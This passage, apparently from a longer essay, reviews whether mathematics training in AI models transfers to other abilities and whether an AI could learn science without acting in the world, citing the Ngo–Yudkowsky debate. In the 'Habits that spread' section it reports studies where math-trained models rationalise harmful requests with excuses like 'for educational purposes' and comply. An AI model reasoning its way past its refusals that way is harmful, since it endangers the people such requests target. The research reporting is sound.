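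There is no serious doubt that the proof is correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Two of the programs that checked every step come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

Most of the 17 million lines turned out to be unnecessary. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. Even the readable version is less than a fiftieth of the original length, so "shallow mind" is a worse description of Claude than it first seemed. But Sernau and Claude were condensing an existing proof, and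 Claude and Alpöge may have needed the long version to find it.

### Why the generalists are ahead

Little is public about how the companies trained these models. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say that an internal research model found their algorithm, but they don't say what it was trained on. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model was also internal, and most public accounts of the Riemann proof identify the model only as Claude. Claude is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic could have given the research version far more practice in mathematics than the public one. If so, the successful models of 2026 may be specialists in the same sense as the Goedel prover, with general pretraining followed by training on an enormous amount of mathematics.

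General-purpose models would probably be ahead even if general text were useless for proving theorems, because they attract more funding. OpenAI and Anthropic fund training by selling models that write code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer, while a system that only proves theorems has few customers. Minimo was developed on an academic budget, and no company is known to have trained a mathematics-only system with resources close to those behind Claude.

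The cost of running a model is a less convincing explanation. The 16 million tokens behind the 3SUM result would cost about $800 at the rate Willison used, so some great results are evidently inexpensive once the model exists, although the Navier–Stokes agents wrote roughly 8,000 times as many tokens. Training costs much more, and a narrow system would also be at its greatest disadvantage there.

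DeepMind offers a better comparison, because the specialised and general systems came from the same company. In 2024 its specialised provers, then the best in the world, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 a version of Gemini working in ordinary English reached gold, as did an OpenAI model. This is some evidence that training on general data helps. But methods and computing power also improved that year, and a company that needs one model for many tasks has reasons to develop it besides mathematics.

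General-purpose models seem to have two advantages at any budget. First, they can read the mathematical literature, nearly all of which exists only in human languages. The 3SUM algorithm depended on a 1982 paper, and the Riemann proof used ideas from half a century of number theory. A prover that knew only Lean's library would have had to rediscover most of that. Second, they can take advice. Alpöge guided Claude for weeks, but nobody can suggest to a Lean-only prover that it combine two ideas from an easier problem. OpenAI's October results are a partial exception, since most came from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary.

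Both advantages come from reading *mathematics* in English, which a narrow system could also do, and AlphaProof did some of this. Mathematical papers use a small part of English, and a model could plausibly learn that part without reading about everyday subjects such as politics or weddings. The published descriptions of the 2026 proofs include no step that needed knowledge of such subjects. That knowledge could still have helped in ways that aren't visible in a proof, for example by making the model better at planning a long piece of work, but only an experiment could show whether it did.

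### The missing experiment

The experiment would train several models with the same design, the same mathematics and the same total computing power. Ordinary training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²². If 100 billion of those tokens were mathematics, including papers, textbooks and Lean, the models would differ only in how they used the other 200 billion.

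| Model | Mathematical data | Rest of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 100 billion tokens | General text |
| Mathematician | The same 100 billion | More proofs, which it generates and Lean checks |
| Control | The same 100 billion | Exercises with meaningless symbols |

The compute used to generate the extra proofs would have to count toward the mathematician's compute budget. All three systems would then get the same reinforcement learning with Lean and the same amount of time to attempt theorems first published after the training data ended.

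If the generalist won and its lead grew with model size, general text would be contributing something that mathematical practice doesn't replace. If the control did as well as the generalist, the benefit of text would come mostly from its structure and little from world knowledge. If the mathematician caught up, as AlphaGeometry 2's untaught model did, general text would speed up learning but wouldn't be necessary.

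Removing general knowledge from mathematical text would be difficult. Zeng and colleagues had to discard more than half their documents to remove most of the mathematics from general text, and the reverse is harder. Textbooks contain many problems about trains and ladders, and much of probability theory began with gambling. A strict filter would remove the theory along with the references to dice, while a loose one would let the AI learn a fair amount about people. Researchers would probably have to try several filters and check whether the results depended on the choice.

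The other obstacle is money. A university could afford the experiment with models the size of GPT-2, but those are too weak to prove anything interesting. At the size of Claude, a company would have to spend a lot on a model that it expected to be worse at nearly everything its customers want. Models with a few billion parameters, about the size of AlphaProof's, would be a sensible compromise if researchers trained them at several sizes. The gap in performance between models trained with and without general text would reveal little about Claude if measured at only one size. If the gap steadily widened or closed as the models grew, that would be the first good evidence of how much general text helps a mathematician that strong.

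## What training on mathematics does to other abilities

Nobody has yet run the experiment to show how much general text helps an AI that is strong at mathematics. Researchers have done much more work on the reverse question of whether further training on mathematics alone makes a language model better or worse at everything else. Their results bear on the dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because if proving theorems and persuading people use the same machinery, practice at one should improve the other. Human skills don't always transfer this way. For example, Indian children who calculate well at a market stall often can't do similar sums on a school test.

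### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers had tuned these models for reasoning, and they did well at mathematics. The team sorted its tests into mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical questions) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each test they took the gain relative to the base model, which is the model before this tuning, and then averaged the gains in each group:

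ΔR(group) = average of (new score − old score) / old score

Transferability Index = 100 × ΔR(other group) / ΔR(mathematics)

An index of 100 means that other scores rose by the same proportion as the mathematics scores, and a negative index means that the other scores fell.

The team also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of Alibaba's model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy to reproduce correct solutions from a larger Qwen model. They trained another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

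| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
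| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised the four mathematics scores by 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 175.9%. It raised the scores on the last four tests by 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 51.6%. The index is the second average as a percentage of the first, or 29.3. The fine-tuned copy gained 157% in mathematics but lost 65% on the last four tests, so its index is −41.2.

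Most of that 29.3 comes from CoQA, where the base model scored very low, and without CoQA the index would be about 5. The index can also mislead when the gain in mathematics is small, because it divides by that gain. A third copy, fine-tuned on solutions without long reasoning, hardly improved at mathematics, so its index was −250, even though it lost less on the last four tests than the other fine-tuned copy (45% rather than 65%).

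The wider survey showed the same split between training methods. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine of the fine-tuned models with listed scores had a negative index, while five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, eight of the nine fine-tuned models and all six reinforcement-learning models had a positive index. Huan and colleagues write that most models strong in mathematics fail to transfer their gains, but these figures support that only for tasks that need little reasoning.

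### Changes inside the models

Huan and colleagues think fine-tuning does more damage because it pulls a model toward text that another model wrote, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives. They checked this by comparing the probabilities each model assigns to the next word before and after training. Their measure, KL divergence, is zero when the two sets are identical. On instruction-following prompts, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after fine-tuning on the solutions without long reasoning.

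One prompt asked for a resignation email to a boss. Reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of only 14 words or word fragments in the model's reply, including "formally". Fine-tuning on long solutions had changed 158, including many uses of "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively", which are more useful for working through a hard equation than for writing a resignation email.

The team also measured how much training had shifted the models' internal activity. On mathematics, the average shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after fine-tuning on long solutions. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though one copy had improved on those tasks and the other had collapsed. The size of the shift therefore doesn't explain the result very well, and what changed probably matters more.

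### Right answers in the wrong form

The fine-tuned copy's collapse to 2.3% on HaluEval looks odd, because the questions are yes-or-no and guessing should get about half of them right. Ignorance can't explain a score that low. The model had probably stopped answering in a format that the scoring program accepts.

The same problem can exaggerate gains. In Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a planning score from 10.7 to 65.4, and this increase accounts for most of the apparent transfer to other reasoning. But in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the same base model at 54.3 on that planning test. With that starting score, Huan and colleagues' index for other reasoning would have been about 14 instead of the reported 79.6.

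In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Its average on 12 general reasoning tests rose from 33.8 to 43.8, but three of the tests accounted for about four-fifths of the rise. One of the three was MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 9.2 to 45.7. MMLU-Pro's questions cover subjects such as law and biology and have up to ten options, so guessing would score roughly 9.2. The model can't have learned much law from mathematics problems. More likely, it already had many of the answers stored and learned to state them properly.

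*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised a model's score on 500 standard mathematics problems from 13% to 55%, partly because the original model hadn't put its answers where the scorer looked for them.

### Long solutions and long training

The style of the mathematics solutions also affects how a model reasons elsewhere, so form doesn't explain everything. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of training on mathematics. The table gives one model for each, with its scores on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LogiQA (logic problems in words) before and after training.

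| Training | GPQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on mathematical text | 23.2 → 25.3 | 26.3 → 27.3 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, science and engineering questions | 30.0 → 28.6 | 37.0 → 33.8 |
| Fine-tuning on short mathematics solutions | 30.0 → 27.9 | 37.0 → 34.9 |
| Fine-tuning on long mathematics solutions | 50.0 → 55.1 | 65.4 → 73.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 44.4 → 48.5 | 26.6 → 35.3 |

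The models in these rows were trained from different base models, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods exactly. The GPQA result in the first row means little, because guessing among four options gives 25%. Extra pretraining on mathematics raised that model's scores on six of eight general reasoning tests, but raised another model's scores on only four of eight.

The result for long solutions is more striking because the model had trained on only 817 mathematics problems. It also wrote much longer answers to everything after training, using about 2,300 tokens on a typical LogiQA question instead of 414. To test whether length mattered, Zhou and colleagues took a similar set of about 1,000 mostly mathematical problems and had GPT-4o shorten the solutions. Training on the long solutions raised the LogiQA score from 65.4 to 73.9, while training on the short ones lowered it to 59.6.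 Since the problems were the same, the benefit must have come from how the solutions worked through them.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that long solutions did so much damage in Huan and colleagues' experiment because the training stopped too early. Ren and Wang's team fine-tuned the same base model on about 20,000 long mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, they found a similar pattern of a large gain in mathematics and mixed results elsewhere. They then continued for eight passes. Scores on several other tests fell at first, while the model wrote very long answers that kept exploring dead ends. Later the answers became shorter, correct ones contained more checking, and the scores recovered. By the end, science scores had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, programming from 37.5% to 55.1% and instruction following from 64.2%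 to 68.9%.

The solutions didn't need to contain much mathematics. Ren and colleagues also trained the model on long worked attempts at Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. This raised its science score to 53.0% and its programming score to 43.8%, although instruction following fell slightly. Countdown gives a model practice in trying an approach, checking whether it works and backtracking if it doesn't, which also helps with chemistry questions. Weaker models mostly learned to write at length without improving.

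The amount of data matters too. In Hou and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning generated eight attempts at each problem, while ordinary fine-tuning used one correct solution. When they gave fine-tuning as many attempts, about 138,000, it matched reinforcement learning on general reasoning. Including the roughly 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers helped. With one solution per problem, training on attempts from a version of the model itself transferred better than training on solutions from a stronger model, which supports Huan and colleagues' suspicion about other models' text. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also concludes that fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning with suitable data. The common claim that fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises therefore seems to reflect mostly how people have usually run the two methods.

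### Where the gains stop

Reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't reliably improve other abilities either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model and Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
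| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Questions about a passage | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting false statements | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on science, planning and tool use. Qwen also got worse at following instructions and spotting false statements, although Huan and colleagues had seen small gains with the same base model and problems. Small differences in training or testing can evidently reverse a change of a few points, so a single score is weak evidence.

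Some of these losses have little to do with intelligence. One tool-use question called for five facts about axolotls. The base model made one correct request to a fact-finding tool. After training on mathematics, the model made the same request, but then generated the rest of the exchange itself and repeated the request several times, so its answer counted as wrong.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a clearer limit to which abilities mathematics training improves. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model on 40,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on programming and on questions about law, finance, medicine and tables of facts. It improved at mathematics and programming but got notably worse at the rest. The gap between mathematics and the other subjects widened during training, then levelled off. The model had already learned long reasoning from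 DeepSeek-R1, a leading reasoning model of early 2025, so it probably had less to gain than a base model that had not been trained to work through problems.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models separately on six kinds of problem. Models got better at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but they mostly needed direct practice to get better at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and reading tables. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, two 32-billion-parameter models trained mainly on mathematics scored about 1%, while one also trained on logic puzzles scored 45%.

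That failure is surprising if mathematics trains general reasoning, since a Zebra puzzle is close to pure deduction. Yet in Zhou and colleagues' study, training a different model on 817 long mathematics solutions raised its score on similar puzzles from 26% to 45%. That model had already had general training in following instructions, and it wrote much longer reasoning before answering.

Other studies fall between these results. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that general reasoning and programming held steady or improved slightly after reinforcement learning on mathematics. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning brings limited gains outside mathematics but does less damage than fine-tuning.

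### Habits that spread

Training on mathematics also teaches habits, which can spread to other tasks even when the skill doesn't. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on mathematics solutions that put the final answer in a box. When they asked it for gift advice, facts and technical instructions, it boxed its answer to only 10.3% of the prompts. The rate rose to 94.5% when each training solution began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer.

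De la Fuente and Conmy call this sentence a reason, but it is really a general rule. The rule spreads the habit partly because a model that has just written that it always boxes its answers will tend to box the next one. But the rule didn't have to come first, and the habit spread just as well (97.4%) when training ignored the boxed answers and taught only the rest of each solution.

When De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the rule with "This is one question from a larger set of problems," the model boxed 62.5% of its answers outside mathematics, even though the sentence doesn't mention boxes. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%. They have no explanation for this. The result suggests that a developer can't tell from reading the training data whether a habit will spread beyond mathematics.

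Training on mathematics can also weaken a model's refusals. Ren and colleagues found that their models became more likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on long mathematics solutions. While reasoning, the models would produce excuses such as "for educational purposes" and then give the dangerous answer. The effect was much smaller when the training solutions left out the long reasoning. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered Qwen's score on a test of refusing harmful requests from 74.0 to 66.3. Neither set of mathematics problems was about harm. The training may reinforce a habit of trying different approaches until one produces an answer, which is useful in algebra but may also make refusals easier to get around.

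### Old abilities or new ones

All these language models were pretrained on general text before their further training on mathematics, which is the main limit on what the studies can show. When a model's science score rises after mathematics practice, the practice may have given it a new ability or made an existing one easier to use.

A lot of the evidence favours the second explanation. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested Qwen before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, with up to 1,024 tries at each problem in the 2024 AIME contest. Training doubled its success rate on a single try, from 16% to 33%. But with all 1,024 tries, the base model solved 27 of the 30 problems and the trained model only 25. That difference could easily be chance, but the trained model showed no sign of solving problems that the base model couldn't. Across 16 tries, it used an average of 2.66 methods per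 question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Training seems to have made it pick good methods more often.

One exception is BoxNet, a planning task in which a model has to move boxes to their targets. The trained Qwen model solved 51 of 100 problems within 1,024 tries, and the base model solved 34. So training on mathematics may sometimes extend what a model can do, especially on tasks where it almost never succeeded before. But the base model might have had the necessary methods and used them too rarely for them to appear in 1,024 tries.

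Transfer from other subjects to mathematics fits the same explanation. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a model further on logic puzzles alone, and its ceiling on hard mathematics problems rose from 16% to 36%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that practice in any of four subjects improved a small Qwen model's mathematics, while its logic barely improved without logic practice. Both that paper and Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen so much mathematics in pretraining that almost any practice in reasoning could bring out what they had learned.

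### The fear and the hope

The results are mixed on whether mathematical skill will spread in the way some people fear. Practice at mathematics often improves programming, which can be used to do harm, and sometimes improves science. But it did little for law, finance or medicine in Hu and colleagues' tests, and none of these studies measured persuasion or the ability to pursue a plan in the world over weeks. Yudkowsky's view also implies that transfer should grow as systems get better at mathematics. Ren and colleagues did see more transfer in stronger models, but Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained mainly in the subjects they had trained on. The largest models in either debate had about 32 billion parameters and were far weaker than those that proved famous theorems in 2026, so results from them can't show what happens at that level.

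There is less reason to hope that mathematical skill will stay contained if the model starts out as a general-purpose one. Training such a model only on mathematics doesn't remove its other knowledge, even when its other scores collapse. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, science scores fell and then recovered during further training on mathematics. That training couldn't have supplied the missing chemistry, so the model must have had the knowledge all along. A developer who wanted a prover without knowledge of other subjects would therefore need better evidence than a low score on a general test, and would also have to recheck which requests the model refuses.

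Ngo's original prover would start with random parameters and learn only mathematics, so it would have no earlier knowledge for training to bring out. We can therefore infer very little about it from these studies. The most relevant result may be Michael Hu's finding that practice with brackets helped a model learn English faster. A finished prover might likewise learn other subjects faster, as Yudkowsky's idea of shared machinery suggests, but someone would still have to teach it those subjects.

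## Whether science can be learned without acting in the world

Lean can check whether a theorem prover's proof is correct, but to find out whether a new drug will damage people's livers, someone has to give it to animals or people, or find records of an earlier test. When Ngo and Yudkowsky moved from discussing theorems to discussing science in 2021, they gave three reasons why an AI scientist is a harder case than an AI mathematician.

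One problem is that people have to understand and judge the answers. People can trust a Lean proof that nobody has read, but a theory about the cause of a disease is worth little until somebody finds it convincing enough to test. Developers would probably reward the AI for theories that people find convincing, which aren't always the true ones.

Scientific hypotheses are also about the real world. Ngo said this requires a lot of real-world knowledge, but Yudkowsky was concerned that the AI would be modelling the real world at all. To explain an odd reading from an instrument, the AI has to work out what caused it, which could be the thing under study, a loose cable or something the AI did itself. Yudkowsky added that human mathematicians seem to do this kind of reasoning too, and that it may be inseparable from mathematics. In that case, a good enough theorem prover might also gain some ability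 to do science, which is not very reassuring.

Finally, much of science involves planning experiments. An experiment is useful if rival hypotheses predict different results, so the planner has to search for an arrangement of things in the world that will have particular effects, as someone planning a burglary does.

### A matter of degree

Ngo replied that modelling the world is a matter of degree. At one end are physics equations that hardly differ from mathematics problems, and at the other are humans moving around in bodies. He thought that video and sound from a body the AI is steering are very different from a file of the latest results from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. He thought that data closer to the files than to the body might be enough to train an AI scientist, though he didn't claim that the files alone would be. Such an AI could be good at science but know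 very little about itself, including that it was an AI in training. Nearly every organism has some model of itself, but Ngo doubted that an AI would acquire one by accident.

He argued similarly that good science requires affecting the world far less than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the machinery a system needs to have any such effect. He compared this to asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine, which is hardly more reasonable than asking them for a hundred million. His reply is good if planning experiments takes one indivisible skill, as making a vaccine more or less does, but weaker if simple rules can choose useful experiments.

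Ngo also imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days, which would understand the results very well but forget what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold, and mentioned a language model that had trained on a few hundred tokens at a time and then handled about 4,000. By 2026 people could leave Claude working for weeks. But developers now train models for long tasks, so this doesn't show that the ability would have appeared without such training.

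Yudkowsky's one substantial concession was that an AI that only studied observations it had no hand in producing would be more dangerous than a mathematician but maybe less dangerous than an active scientist. He worried that training might produce an active scientist anyway, if that were a simple way to get the answers. In a later exchange, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans*, he asked whether a system that solves scientific problems has a little goal-oriented mind inside it that builds and adjusts mental models to make predictions.

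How much science such an observer could learn is partly a mathematical question.

### What watching can't show

Suppose a system has records of a million cells. Genes X and Y are each on in half of the cells, and they are in the same state in 80% of them. So both are on in 40% of cells, both are off in 40%, only X is on in 10%, and only Y is on in 10%.

X may cause Y, with Y copying X's state 80% of the time. The probability that both are on is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability that X is on and Y is off is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If Y causes X instead, the same multiplication gives the same probabilities for all four on/off combinations. It is also possible that neither affects the other and both copy a hidden gene about 88.7% of the time, in which case they match with probability 0.887² + 0.113², or roughly 0.8. All three explanations fit the data equally well, whether it covers a million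 cells or a billion.

They come apart when somebody reaches into the cell and forces a gene on.

| | X causes Y | Y causes X | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells left alone: X and Y agree | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| X forced on: Y is on | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Y forced on: X is on | 50% | 80% | 50% |

If Y causes X, forcing X on doesn't affect Y, which stays on in half the cells as before. Suppose a biologist forces X on in 20 cells and finds Y on in 16 of them. Each cell with Y on favours "X causes Y" over "Y causes X" by a factor of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each cell with Y off multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Multiplied across the 20 cells, these give 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or odds of about 47 to 1 that X causes Y, whereas observing a million cells without intervening couldn't distinguish the two hypotheses.

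A preference for simple theories doesn't help, because "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" are equally simple. If those were the only two theories, Scientist AI would average their predictions and give a 65% chance that Y is on after someone forces X on. That estimate fairly reflects its uncertainty, but it isn't the correct probability under either theory.

### Borrowed experiments

An observer can still find out which gene is the cause if it knows more than the four percentages, such as when each gene comes on. If X always comes on an hour before Y, Y isn't switching X on, though a hidden gene could still be switching on both, one after the other.

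Data on inherited variants can give better evidence of whether X causes Y. Suppose some people carry a variant that makes X more likely to be on, so that X is on in 70% of carriers' cells and 30% of other people's. If X causes Y, then Y should be on in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of carriers' cells and 38% of other people's. If Y causes X, or a hidden gene causes both, Y should be on in 50% of each. Geneticists use this method and call it Mendelian randomisation. People inherit the variant more or less at random, so the comparison resembles an experiment in which X is switched on in some people. But the method assumes that the variant affects Y only through X. If it also affects Y in another way, the answer can be wrong without anything in the data looking odd.

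The observer can also read about other people's experiments. A paper about those 20 cells gives a reader the same 47 to 1 evidence the biologist had, provided it's accurate and reports how she picked the cells. If she forced X on only in healthy-looking cells, and healthy cells tend to have Y on anyway, the 16 out of 20 is much weaker evidence.

A language model trained only on text can still learn from more than passive observation, because the scientific literature reports the results of a great many experiments, such as those in which people manipulated cells. The literature doesn't contain the result of an experiment that nobody has done. The model can sometimes work out that result from earlier experiments, but otherwise someone has to run the new one.

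### AlphaFold

DeepMind's AlphaFold, a narrow system with no body, used the results of other people's experiments to learn to predict the shapes of proteins. It chose no experiments itself. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict that shape from the sequence. In 2020, the second version of AlphaFold did this in a blind contest with a typical error of about the width of an atom. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

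AlphaFold had about 170,000 protein structures to learn from. Experimenters had been adding to that collection since 1971, mostly by growing crystals and firing X-rays at them, and a single structure could take months or years. AlphaFold also compared each protein with its relatives in other species. If a change at one position in the chain tends to come with a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. The related sequences are a record of natural experiments, because mutations produced a huge number of changes and the ones that worked survived. AlphaFold was much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

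Its designers supplied some knowledge as well. They built the network so that rotating a protein doesn't change its predicted shape, and designed it to favor consistent distances, so that if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C. They also trained it on its own most confident predictions.

AlphaFold is good evidence for Ngo's view that a narrow system can do excellent scientific work while knowing nothing about people. It's weaker evidence about science as a whole, because people had already chosen the question, agreed on what counts as an answer and measured many answers. Protein folding had become a bit like formal proof, with predictions checked against crystal structures instead of proofs checked by Lean. AlphaFold also doesn't describe how a chain folds, and it was never reliable at predicting what a single mutation would do to the structure. It could have learned to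 recognise the results of folding without learning the physics that produces them.

### Orbits without gravity

Astronomers worked out how planets move without being able to experiment on them. Kepler found that each orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton then explained the ellipses with the same force that makes objects fall on Earth. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would also get from orbits to that force.

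Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next positions. Its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect), even for solar systems it had never seen.

The researchers then gave the network a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to fill in the rest. By Newton's law, this force is

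F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the network's answers were poor. The team also had it predict forces in thousands of simulated systems, and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), which isn't a law of anything. For comparison, the team gave a very simple program the true positions, velocities and masses, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

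Missing information doesn't explain this failure very well. Part of the test does look unfair, because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, and therefore about the size of the force. But Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter. In the larger test, they gave the network two of the true forces from each system it had to predict. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and still got the wrong law, F ∝ m₁ / eʳ.

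Having read about Newton's law of gravitation didn't help the models much either. The team gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the force at 10 of them, and asked for the other 440 values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, though all three models must have come across the law thousands of times. The test was small and the models are now old, so today's might well recognise the pattern. But it illustrates how a model can have relevant world knowledge and fail to use it.

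### Two positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that much of the trouble came from how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code. Before training, the codes of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones, and the network never completely learned which bins were close together. Liu's team gave their network ordinary coordinates instead. Small errors in its predictions then built up until planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, so the team added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors.

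When the researchers gave this network the last 100 positions as input, it learned a model like Kepler's, based on the shape of the orbit. They could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from its internal activity (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When they gave it only the last two positions, it learned a model like Newton's, based on force, and they could read the force with an R² of about 0.999.

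Two positions are enough to predict the next one because they show where the planet is and how fast it's going. Suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where gravity's pull at that distance is also 1, and its position is recorded every 0.2 units of time. It was last at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). If it kept going in a straight line, it would next be at (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity pulls it toward the sun by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, giving (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987). Two positions aren't enough to determine the ellipse, so a network given only two has to compute the pull.

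A network can learn something like Newton's law without a body and without doing experiments, but this one needed the right assumptions, and people who already knew the answer chose them. Liu and colleagues call the assumptions minimal, which is fair for two of them. Limiting the network to exactly two positions is a bigger hint, because it effectively specifies what kind of law to learn. Their task was also easier, with one planet at a time and a sun of fixed mass. The network didn't produce an equation, so only researchers who knew to look for the force could read it from the network.

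The Keplerian network also predicted more accurately, because using many positions made it less sensitive to noise, so developers who selected only for accuracy would have kept it. Newton's law is useful for situations that aren't in the records, such as a spacecraft firing its engine halfway through an orbit. An ellipse fitted to the earlier positions can't predict the spacecraft's path after that. Predicting that path is the same kind of problem as predicting what happens to Y when someone forces X on.

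### A program that invents mass

Other systems do write down laws. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with the positions of objects over time, measured with some error, and looks for formulas that hold. It works on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, from a single moving ball to four balls joined by four springs. In each round it picks an experiment and a few concepts, searches for relationships between them, and saves anything useful as a new concept or law.

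The program starts without the concept of mass. It can derive one measure of mass by hanging balls from the same spring and recording how far the spring stretches, and another from how quickly a ball on a spring bounces back and forth. Physicists call these gravitational and inertial mass. The program detects that the two always have the same value and keeps only one.

The program builds up laws in a similar way. In collisions between balls, it finds that the total energy of motion stays the same. With a spring attached, that total changes, because a ball slows down as it stretches the spring. The program then tries adding simple terms to the law until the total is constant again, and so finds the energy stored in the spring. After up to 1,200 rounds, it had on average about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including the conservation of energy and Newton's second law.

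Fang and colleagues somewhat overstate the case when they say that the program does this without prior physical knowledge. It starts with separate terms for balls and springs, the idea that objects have fixed properties, and derivatives, which are most of what anyone needs to define velocity and acceleration. Most importantly, it starts with 46 experiments that people chose well. In some of them, different balls hang from the same spring, which is a very good way to discover mass. The program still found the main laws when the team removed some of the experiments at random, so it didn't depend on any particular one.

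AI-Newton chooses which experiment to look at next, favouring those that seem likely to be informative, but it can only choose from the list, however good it gets at choosing. This is agency in the limited sense, like a prover picking a lemma. In 2021 Yudkowsky had allowed for something of this kind, a system that reasons about causes and effects only within one domain that people have programmed in.

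### Proteins from a general-purpose model

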